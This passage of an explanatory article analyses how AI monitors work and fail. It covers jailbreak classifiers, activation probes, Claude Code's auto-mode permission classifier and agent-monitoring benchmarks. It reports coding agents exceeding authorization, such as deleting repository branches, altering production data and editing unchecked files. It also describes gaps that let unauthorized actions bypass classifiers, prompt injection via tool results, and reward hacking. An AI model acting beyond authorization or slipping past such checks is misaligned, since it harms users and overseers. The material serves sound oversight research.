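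An early alarm also has to take effect immediately. In one test, a bug in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the text.

### Judging the answer together with the question

The 2025 output classifier doesn't receive the user's question, but the meaning of an answer often depends on it. "Heat the second one first" could refer to soup or to something dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use an *exchange classifier*, which checks the question and then evaluates the answer together with it, still scoring a small batch of tokens at a time.

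The exchange classifier uses about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model now reads the output. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a monitor that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, a probe scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination works better than either alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

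### Teaching a probe to wait for evidence

The probe's training data also have one label per exchange. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them later becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe's score toward 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training to address this.

The first change is to average the raw scores over 16 tokens. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and higher scores mean harm is more likely. Suppose ordinary tokens score −4 and a single technical term scores +10. The average is (10 − 15 × 4) / 16, or about −3.1, so the term raises no alarm. If a harmful passage follows ordinary text and each of its tokens scores +4, the average rises above 0 at the passage's ninth token.

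The other change is to give more weight to errors where the probe's score is high. If *z*(*t*) is the averaged score at token *t*, the weight of that token is

*w*(*t*) = exp(*z*(*t*)) / Σ exp(*z*),

where the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. With averaged scores of −4, −4 and +3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the harmless beginning a low score almost without penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight.

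In live use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window. Each new value mixes the latest score with the previous average, so the system stores only one number.

This training should make the probe's alarms fall closer to the harmful passage than those of the 2025 classifier, which is trained to predict harm before it appears. But the tests don't measure how close the alarms fall, because they count a harmful exchange as blocked if an alarm comes at any point.

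### Refusals, cost and detection

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for ways around each system. The last column of the table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are methods that got detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden test questions.

| System | Added compute, relative to the older design | Share of production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries |
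|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The vulnerability rates are based on very few cases. Testers found two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries. The older design's rate would have produced about four, so the difference could be due to chance. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 at the older rate. This is better evidence that judging the answer together with the question helps, although the newer systems also differ in other ways and the test questions changed.

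The two papers' refusal rates are also not directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the earlier figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, each of which can contain several queries, while the later one is a share of queries. In the table, the older design with newly set thresholds has a rate of only 0.073%. By that measure, the final system refuses somewhat less than the older design and slightly more than the exchange classifier alone.

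Its main advantage is that it uses less compute. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, while Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1%.

In automated tests, Sharma and colleagues' system blocked more than 95% of attempts to obtain forbidden chemical-weapons information, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which showed how easily a strict threshold can make a monitor unusable.

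The probe in the newest system escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges ends in a refusal. This false-alarm rate would be far too high if every alarm stopped the answer, but here most alarms only use some extra computation.

None of these rates is per token. If an average answer has 500 tokens and every refusal is a mistake, a refusal rate of 0.05% per query means one false stop per million tokens. For an agent whose 50 actions each count as a query, the same rate would interrupt up to 2.5% of normal episodes.

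### Short training texts and long inputs

A probe that works well on short inputs can fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for cyberattack requests only on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The next table compares their results on long and short inputs. All rates are per input, and the short harmless inputs are ordinary coding requests.

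| Probe | Harmful missed, short | Harmful missed, long | Harmless flagged, short | Harmless flagged, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attention, highest mean in a ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

An *attention probe* also averages over tokens, but it learns how much weight to give each one. This helps little when hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens each keep a small weight, since their combined weight can still exceed that of a short harmful request. The windowed rule avoids this dilution because adding ordinary text can't lower the highest window score.

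The effect of an aggregation rule also depends on how the probe was trained, so a designer has to choose the two together. In the earlier comparison, the single-token maximum flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs. With a probe trained on windowed means, it flagged only 1.85%, and missed 1.73% of the harmful inputs.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* ranks the methods differently. Its probes are meant to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, the plain mean and an average weighted toward high scores worked best, while the maximum and the highest windowed mean usually did worse, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A single word can mislead the probe, as when it flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency exit".

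The two results are compatible. Averaging works for properties that show throughout a text, while taking the maximum over windows works for a short harmful passage in a long one. An agent monitor may have to detect both, and a designer who runs both rules has to divide the permitted false alarms between them.

The best probe in the high-stakes study found only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation. The best language-model monitor found 55%, using roughly a million times as much compute. The study, like Anthropic's system, uses the probe as a first filter and sends uncertain cases to a larger model.

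### When every token has its own label

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted to mark the invented details in an answer, so they needed labels for individual tokens. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

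They labeled the answers as follows:

1. A model writes a long answer to a question that calls for many specific facts.
2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picks out the entities and searches the web for evidence about each one.
3. It labels each entity as supported, unsupported or impossible to decide. Obeso and colleagues count the last two groups as hallucinated.
4. Every token in an entity gets that entity's label, and all other tokens count as normal.

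These labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. In texts with deliberately inserted mistakes, the procedure found 729 of the 904 mistakes (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Part of any probe's measured error may therefore come from the labels.

A label can also cover too many tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only "02" is wrong. Training therefore combines a loss for each token with a loss for the whole entity, based on its highest token score. The entity loss is low when at least one token in a hallucinated entity scores high and every token in a supported entity scores low.

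On long answers by Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it would score a random hallucinated entity above a random supported one 87% of the time. A version that also trains small additions to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the simple probe found 65% of hallucinated entities and the version with trained additions found 72%.

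The 10% false positive rate is per entity, so an answer with 20 correct entities would contain two false flags on average, and 88% of such answers would contain at least one if the errors were independent. The test also covers only tokens inside labeled entities, so it measures how well the probe distinguishes wrong names and dates from correct ones, but not how often it would falsely flag other words.

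Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the answer at the first high-scoring token and replacing the whole answer with "I don't know". The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The token scores are more useful for pointing a reader to doubtful details than for deciding whether to show the answer.

Answer length mattered here too. On long answers, probes trained on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on short ones by less than 0.05.

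For harmful content, it can be hard to define even where an alarm should fire. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced a dataset of 29,000 questions and answers with token-level labels, but the test data for stopping times in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) mark only the sentence where the unsafe content begins.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) compared the position of each alarm with the first unsafe token that people had marked in 300 responses. Two classifiers trained on token labels tended to stop responses too early, apparently because they reacted to keywords. An early alarm counts as a success if testers check only whether the monitor stopped a harmful response, but it points a reviewer to the wrong passage. The same keyword might also lead the classifier to stop a harmless response.

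### Ordinary tokens in a harmful command

Text in a chat can do harm as soon as the user reads it, whereas an agent's command does nothing until it runs. Suppose the phone company's agent is about to transfer a landline and enters another customer's number. A token monitor might stop it at the first wrong digit, but a monitor that checks the finished command before it runs can prevent the transfer just as well.

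The tokens in this command are also ordinary. The command looks like any other transfer, and the number belongs to a real customer, but it is the wrong number for this request. Obeso and colleagues describe a similar limit in detecting factual errors. An answer can connect two real entities in a false way, so there is no invented entity to flag.

A token probe might still detect such errors, because the activations at one token also depend on earlier text. The score at the last digit could in principle reflect a conflict with the customer's request. But the monitor would then be using that token to judge the whole action.

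Agent episodes are also long. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median length of 36,000 tokens. A monitor that stops the agent at any flagged token would therefore need a lower false-alarm rate than the one in two million calculated earlier for 20,000 tokens.

### Probes on agent episodes

Several studies from 2026 read an agent's activations at only one or a few points per step. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), for example, uses probes to detect faulty tool calls. Probes on the model's middle layers also recognized kinds of errors absent from their training data.

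In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) asked whether probes can predict an unsafe action before the agent takes it. Sinha tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which some tool results contain instructions from an outsider. An agent may read these instructions and ignore them, so Sinha distinguished *exposure* (the text is present) from *commitment* (the agent goes on to make the unsafe call).

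In the main experiment, a probe trained to separate unsafe runs from all others mostly detected exposure. It distinguished exposed but safe runs from clean ones with an AUC of 1.00, but before the action it predicted which exposed runs would become unsafe with an AUC of only 0.67. A monitor based on this probe would often flag agents that were behaving correctly.

Training only on exposed runs raised the same type of probe's score to 0.76. A better type reached 0.85, up to two steps before the unsafe call, but a simple classifier that read only the visible text did equally well. Both scored lower, at about 0.80 and 0.78, when training and test runs came from different tasks. The probes did give early warning, but on these tasks the activations added little to what the text already showed.

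A probe that ranks attempts well can still fail to produce useful alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) also used AgentDojo, with ten attempts at each case. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 for single attempts. Gao used separate data to set the probe's threshold so that safe attempts would cause an alarm in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

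A different probe caught 2 of the 38 at the same limit. It caught 20 with the limit at 10%, but 18.7% of safe attempts set off alarms, so the threshold hadn't carried over to the new tasks.

Part of the problem is the change of unit, since each case gives the monitor ten chances to raise a false alarm. Gao presents the ten attempts as a stress test, and the results don't show how the probes would do on an agent that tries each task only once. There were also few unsafe cases.

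Other probes are used to predict whether an episode will fail, since stopping episodes that are likely to fail saves compute. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round for two models on one set of tasks. For one of these models on another set, the AUC was only 0.59 after the first round but rose to 0.90 by the third.

Such a probe may only have learned to recognize difficult tasks, in which case it would rank episodes well without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. This concern motivates *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which compares its probes with a baseline that uses only how long the episode has lasted.

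Scoring every token is more useful when a single action contains a lot of text. If an agent is writing a 2,000-line program, an alarm at line 300 can stop it before it writes the rest and show the reviewer where to start. Token scores can also cover the agent's reasoning before it issues a command. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looked for signs that models were exploiting flaws in how their work is graded, and found that these signs often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the final output.

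Probes are also fast enough to run all the time. Gao found that recording the activations caused no measurable delay for single requests and a 0.067% delay when the model processed eight at once. An agent's developer could therefore have a probe score every token and use a high score only to send the next action to a slower monitor before the agent takes it.

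## Flagging actions: the permission classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve every file change and shell command. In March 2026 Anthropic launched *auto mode*, in which a language model classifier judges proposed actions in the user's place and blocks the ones it considers dangerous (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The scoring unit and the alarm unit are both the action, and the detection delay is zero if the classifier recognizes the first bad action.

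Anthropic says it made the change because users had stopped reading the permission requests. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of them and that some turned them off altogether. Anthropic had also logged internal incidents in which one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction and another tried to alter a production database. Anthropic calls such actions *overeager*, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorized.

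### Which actions the classifier checks

Most actions never reach the classifier. The March design sorts them into three tiers:

1. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run immediately. So do commands that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule, such as one for a particular test command.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review them later with version control, which records changes to the files.
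3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

The first two tiers save time and give the classifier fewer chances to raise a false alarm. But improving the classifier cannot prevent harm from actions it never receives.

Anthropic narrowed these exemptions. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits to protected files inside the project folder, such as the repository's internal records and the agent's own settings, also go to the classifier. Users who are willing to wait longer can send nearly all shell commands there, including those that match a narrow rule.

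An "action" can still contain many operations. If the agent joins several commands in one line, the classifier judges the whole line. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does. In Code Mode, an optional setting, the agent writes a program that calls several tools. The classifier judges that program once rather than judging each call, so a block stops the harmless calls along with the bad one.

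Auto mode also checks a larger unit when the agent delegates work to a second agent. The classifier first judges the task description, then each of the second agent's actions, and finally all the finished work together. The last check can catch a problem that built up over several actions, but only after those actions have run. If the classifier finds one, Claude Code delivers the second agent's report with a warning.

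### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the proposed action, the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had already approved something. It also withholds the results of tool calls, which can contain instructions planted by an outsider. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

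Anthropic also tested the classifier with other context. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. When the classifier saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding tool results from the classifier makes some actions harder to judge. Suppose the user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and tries to cancel one called abc123. The classifier can't check whether that job belongs to the user, or even whether the agent found the name in the list or invented it.

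Later versions give the classifier selected facts instead of full results. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and tells the classifier. Such additions were the main change Anthropic made after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into recorded coding runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of these attacks, but detection also improved on attacks it had never received. The new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

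The classifier can also lose context during a long episode. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code condenses long conversations, and if this removes the user's message, the classifier no longer enforces the restriction. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

### A fast check, then a careful one

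The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it flags or allows the action with a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding; otherwise, the action runs. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation.

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions. All rates are per action.

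| Test set | Type of error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first one flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Out of 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage flags 85, and the second clears 81 of those (about 95%) and blocks the other four. It also wrongly clears about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage caught.

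In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the history of the shared repository. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorize it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

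The 17% figure comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, which probably makes the measured miss rate somewhat too low. The synthetic leaks give a more precise rate, but for a different kind of harm.

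The 0.4% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because Anthropic describes the 10,000 calls only as actual tool calls and doesn't specify whether they include file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the rate per checked action is higher. McHugh raised the same problem about filtered network packets.

### What a false block costs

If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% gives a session with 100 checked actions a 33% chance of at least one false block. With the first stage alone, almost every such session would have a false block. The agents in the earlier company example take 50,000 actions a day, and one of those actions is bad. A classifier that checked every action would produce about 200 false blocks a day and at most one correct block, which would make the system useless if a person had to review each alarm.

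Auto mode instead tells the agent that the action was blocked and why, and instructs it to look for a safer way rather than a way around the block. In 100 sessions of 100 checked actions each, about 40 of the 10,000 actions would be falsely blocked. If every block ended the session, about 33 sessions would fail. If the agent continues, the false blocks usually lead to about 40 extra attempts. A false block is more disruptive when the blocked command is the only way to finish the task, because the agent then needs the user's approval.

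False blocks probably cluster. For example, if the classifier has no information that a server belongs to the company, it may block every upload to that server. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, found at least one block, correct or false, in about 10% of its sessions. If each checked action had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, false blocks alone would affect about 10% of sessions with just 26 checked actions. Gusto's share may be this low because its sessions are short, its blocks cluster, or the classifier has improved since March.

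An agent that continues after a correct block can try again, so Claude Code also applies an aggregation rule to the whole session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it pauses auto mode and asks the user to decide. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action.

Independent false alarms would almost never trigger that rule. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, the chance that three given consecutive actions are all falsely blocked is about one in 16 million, and it would take 5,000 checked actions on average to reach 20 false alarms. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest a common cause. The agent may be persisting with something forbidden, or the classifier may be repeating one mistake. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually occur because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

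Claude Code can return control to a user only if one is present. In the March design, it ended a run that reached the limit with no user to ask. In the current version, such a run continues without the blocked action, so the limit no longer stops an unattended agent.

### The classifier against human reviewers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. To support this decision, it compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

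The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Having people like them review the commands it allowed would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

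The test favors the classifier in some ways. Testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have paid less attention than a developer on a real project. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas most of the misses in the March test involved subtle questions of consent. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% is good evidence that asking about every action wears people out. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

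Real users behave similarly. By August they approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, each of which covers many actions. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, so these rates don't measure vigilance alone. But people seem to consider larger, less frequent requests more carefully.

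### Results per command and per session

Anthropic also studied real use, where it counted sessions instead of the individual commands counted in the experiment with testers. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

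Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from their choosing differently for risky tasks.

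The 89% and the 2.4% describe the same product, but converting one to the other requires knowing how many dangerous actions an agent attempts in a session. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and the agent attempts one, harm follows in 11% of such sessions. If the agent attempts five and the misses are independent, at least one gets through in 44%. If it attempts none, the session is safe whatever the classifier does. The per-session result therefore partly measures the agent's behavior, while the experiment with testers measures only the classifier. The per-session result also counts a session with ten harmful actions only once.

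### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

An independent test produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its exact scope often was not. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In one task, the user asked it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but other people had jobs with similar names. For each task, fixed rules determined which items the agent was allowed to change.

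The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Ji and colleagues recorded whether each was authorized and whether auto mode let it run.

| Actions | Unauthorized, blocked | Unauthorized, allowed | Authorized, allowed | Authorized, blocked | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Never checked (93) | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
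| All (253) | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The overall miss rate of 81% has two causes. In 64 cases, the classifier checked an unauthorized action and allowed it. In the other 51, the agent made the change by editing a file in the project folder, and auto mode doesn't check such edits. Even a perfect classifier would have missed those 51, which are 36% of all the unauthorized actions.

Unchecked actions raise the miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%, but they lower the false-alarm rate from 31.9% to 19.8% because auto mode can't wrongly block an action it doesn't check. A low false-alarm rate for a whole product may therefore partly reflect how little the monitor checks.

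Most of the unchecked harm came from the tasks about stored files. The test environment kept its list of files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a file, it edited that list instead, but it wasn't trying to avoid the classifier. Such edits made up 49 of the 78 unauthorized actions that auto mode allowed in these tasks. The exemption for project files is based on the assumption that they contain source code, which a user can restore. It works less well when changing a file immediately changes a running system. Protected files currently include settings and repository records, but not an ordinary data file like this one.

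Among the checked actions, the classifier often allowed a precise command aimed at the wrong target. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacts to commands that affect many things at once, rather than checking whether the user authorized each target. To check authorization, it would need information about who owns a job or a branch, which is usually in the tool results that Anthropic withholds from it. The classifier was stricter but not much more accurate when tasks involved production systems or other shared resources. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

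Thirteen of the 22 false alarms came from the tasks about restarting services, where the agent retried blocked commands one at a time and each new block counted as another error.

The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested one agent model with simulated tools, using the April 2026 version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed. A language model judged the individual actions, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. The exact rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the 51 changes the classifier never checked follow directly from auto mode's design.

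Auto mode made little difference at the task level. The agent safely completed about 42 tasks (32.8%) with auto mode and about 38 (29.7%) with no permission checks. Each task ran only once in each condition, so four extra successes could easily be chance. Blocking an action also doesn't complete the task, since the agent still has to find the right target.

### When the same command has different effects

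A classifier also can't always predict what a command will do from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes a project's old build files and rebuilds the program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another it deletes the source code and its history.

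Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace. It records which files changed, which sensitive files the command read and what the command tried to send over the network. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason. The scoring unit is still one command, but the context now includes the command's effects.

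The test used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the safe versions. When Caper replaced the classifier in Claude Code, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the safe versions. On a more varied set of 682 tasks from another benchmark, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% with auto mode to 10.0% with Caper.

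Both systems used the same OpenAI model to make decisions, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't measure how auto mode performs with Anthropic's own classifier model. These rates are also per task, so they can't be compared with the per-action miss rates.

Another experiment varied how much the decision model read. Without the report on effects, giving the model the full conversation instead of the command alone cut harm from 44.1% to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but raised the share of safe twins blocked from 52.0% to 61.8%. The extra text made the model block more often without helping it distinguish the two cases. With the report and only the command, harm fell to 1.0% and the model blocked no safe twins.

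Running commands in advance added only about half a second for each command that Caper allowed. But Caper can restore only the isolated copy. It can't take back a message or undo a change on another computer, so Wu and colleagues cut off network access during the trial run. Caper still evaluates commands one at a time, so it can miss harm that is spread over several.

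## Finding the action where an episode goes wrong: StepShield and TrajAD

When a permission classifier blocks a command, the user knows which command triggered the block. But many tests of agent monitors don't check whether the monitor flagged the right step. They label each episode as good or bad, and count a bad one as caught if the monitor flagged any step in it.

Suppose the phone company's agent checks roaming charges in its second action and transfers the wrong customer's landline in its twelfth. A monitor that flags only the roaming check gets full credit for this episode. But a reviewer who investigates the alarm finds a harmless lookup and lets the agent continue to the transfer. If the alarm stops the agent automatically, it prevents the transfer only by luck, and the same monitor will probably stop many good episodes too.

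### Measuring when the first alarm comes

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a test that scores monitors partly on where in an episode they raise the alarm. It contains 9,429 episodes of coding agents at work, all written by language models. The researchers collected 127 patterns of misbehavior from deployed agents, security databases and incident reports, such as an agent that copies access keys to an outside server. Each pattern has episodes in which the agent does its task properly and matching ones in which it starts to misbehave at a chosen step, the *divergence point*. Reviewers who independently marked this step agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

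The main results come from 216 episodes, half of them bad, whose patterns were not used to develop the monitors. A monitor receives each step before the agent carries it out, without access to later steps, and only its first alarm counts.

Let *r* be the divergence point and *d* the step with the first alarm. Felicia and colleagues define two measures over the bad episodes that the monitor detects:

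- The *Early Intervention Rate* is the share of these episodes in which *r* ≤ *d* ≤ *r* + 3. An alarm before the divergence point earns no credit.
- The *Intervention Gap* is the average of *d* − *r*. A negative gap means that the alarms tend to come before anything has gone wrong.

Suppose two monitors watch five bad episodes, each of which diverges at step 10.

| Monitor | Step of first alarm in each episode | Episodes caught | Early Intervention Rate | Intervention Gap |
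|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 11, 10, 17, none | 80% | 75% | +2.0 |
| B | 3, 5, 10, 2, 7 | 100% | 20% | −4.6 |

Monitor B catches every episode, but only one of its alarms is timely. The Early Intervention Rate leaves out missed episodes, so it is best to multiply it by the share of episodes caught. By that measure, monitor A catches 60% of all bad episodes in time and monitor B catches 20%. The gap can mislead on its own, because an alarm five steps early and another five steps late average to a gap of zero.

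### Text patterns and a language-model judge

Felicia and colleagues compared four monitors. StaticGuard searches each step for 847 text patterns associated with security problems. ConstraintGuard applies 23 kinds of fixed rules, such as a ban on contacting unapproved internet addresses. LLMJudge has GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each step using the previous five steps as context. HybridGuard combines StaticGuard's text patterns with LLMJudge.

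| Monitor | Bad episodes caught | Clean episodes flagged | Early Intervention Rate | Intervention Gap | All bad episodes caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 | 20% |
| ConstraintGuard | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 | 2% |
| LLMJudge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 | 85% |
| HybridGuard | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 | 30% |

The text patterns caught almost as large a share of bad episodes as the judge did. But only 23% of their detections were timely, slightly below the 24% that a monitor would reach by flagging a random step in every episode. Ordinary code that came before the misbehavior triggered most of their alarms.

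The judge usually flagged the divergence point itself. All of its detections of destructive actions were timely, compared with 72% for subtle changes to access permissions. Three security engineers who reviewed 100 bad episodes step by step had a timely detection rate of 92% as a group.

HybridGuard performs much worse than the judge because of how it divides the work. Text patterns check every step first, and their result is final whenever they classify the step as safe or unsafe with high confidence. Only the uncertain steps, about 26%, go to the judge. This cuts the judge's cost by about three quarters, but a confident false alarm at step 3 stands because the judge never reviews it. Auto mode avoids this problem because its slower second stage reviews everything the first stage flags.

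HybridGuard also caught fewer bad episodes than either of its parts alone, probably because each part can clear steps that the other would have flagged. The text patterns keep some bad steps from reaching the judge, and the judge dismisses some weak pattern matches that would otherwise have counted as alarms.

### Converting the false-alarm rates

StepShield's false-alarm rates are per episode, and its episodes average 12.7 steps. If false alarms on different steps are independent, the patterns' episode rate of 77.8% corresponds to about 11% per step, and the judge's 5.6% to about 0.45%.

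The patterns' false-alarm rate per step explains much of their bad timing. The divergence point falls near the middle of an episode on average, so about six normal steps come before it. At 11% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in those six steps is about one half. Only the first alarm counts, so in about half of the bad episodes the counted alarm comes before the bad step. At the judge's rate, the chance of a false alarm in those six steps is under 3%.

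With a false-alarm rate of 0.45% per step, the judge would still wrongly flag many longer episodes, including about 20% of normal episodes with 50 steps.

In StepShield's larger test set, 639 of 7,935 episodes are bad, a base rate of 8.1%. The next table shows the precision that the held-out results imply at this and lower base rates. The last row uses o4-mini instead of GPT-4.1-mini. o4-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model that caught 88% of bad episodes and flagged 0.9% of clean ones.

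| Monitor | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 8.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Judge, GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Judge, o4-mini | 90% | 50% | 9% |

If one episode in 1,000 were bad, fewer than one in 50 of the GPT-4.1-mini judge's alarms would be correct. o4-mini's figures depend on a single false alarm in 108 clean episodes, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. At that rate, its precision would also be under 2% with one bad episode in 1,000.

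The held-out results may also overstate the judge's performance. Felicia and colleagues ran further experiments on 1,278 episodes from the patterns they had used during development. On these, the judge flagged 36.4% of clean episodes and StaticGuard flagged 18.6%, whereas the judge had the lower rate on the held-out episodes. The judge caught 62% of bad episodes, and 59% of its detections were timely. With these figures, its precision at a base rate of 8.1% would be 13% instead of 60%.

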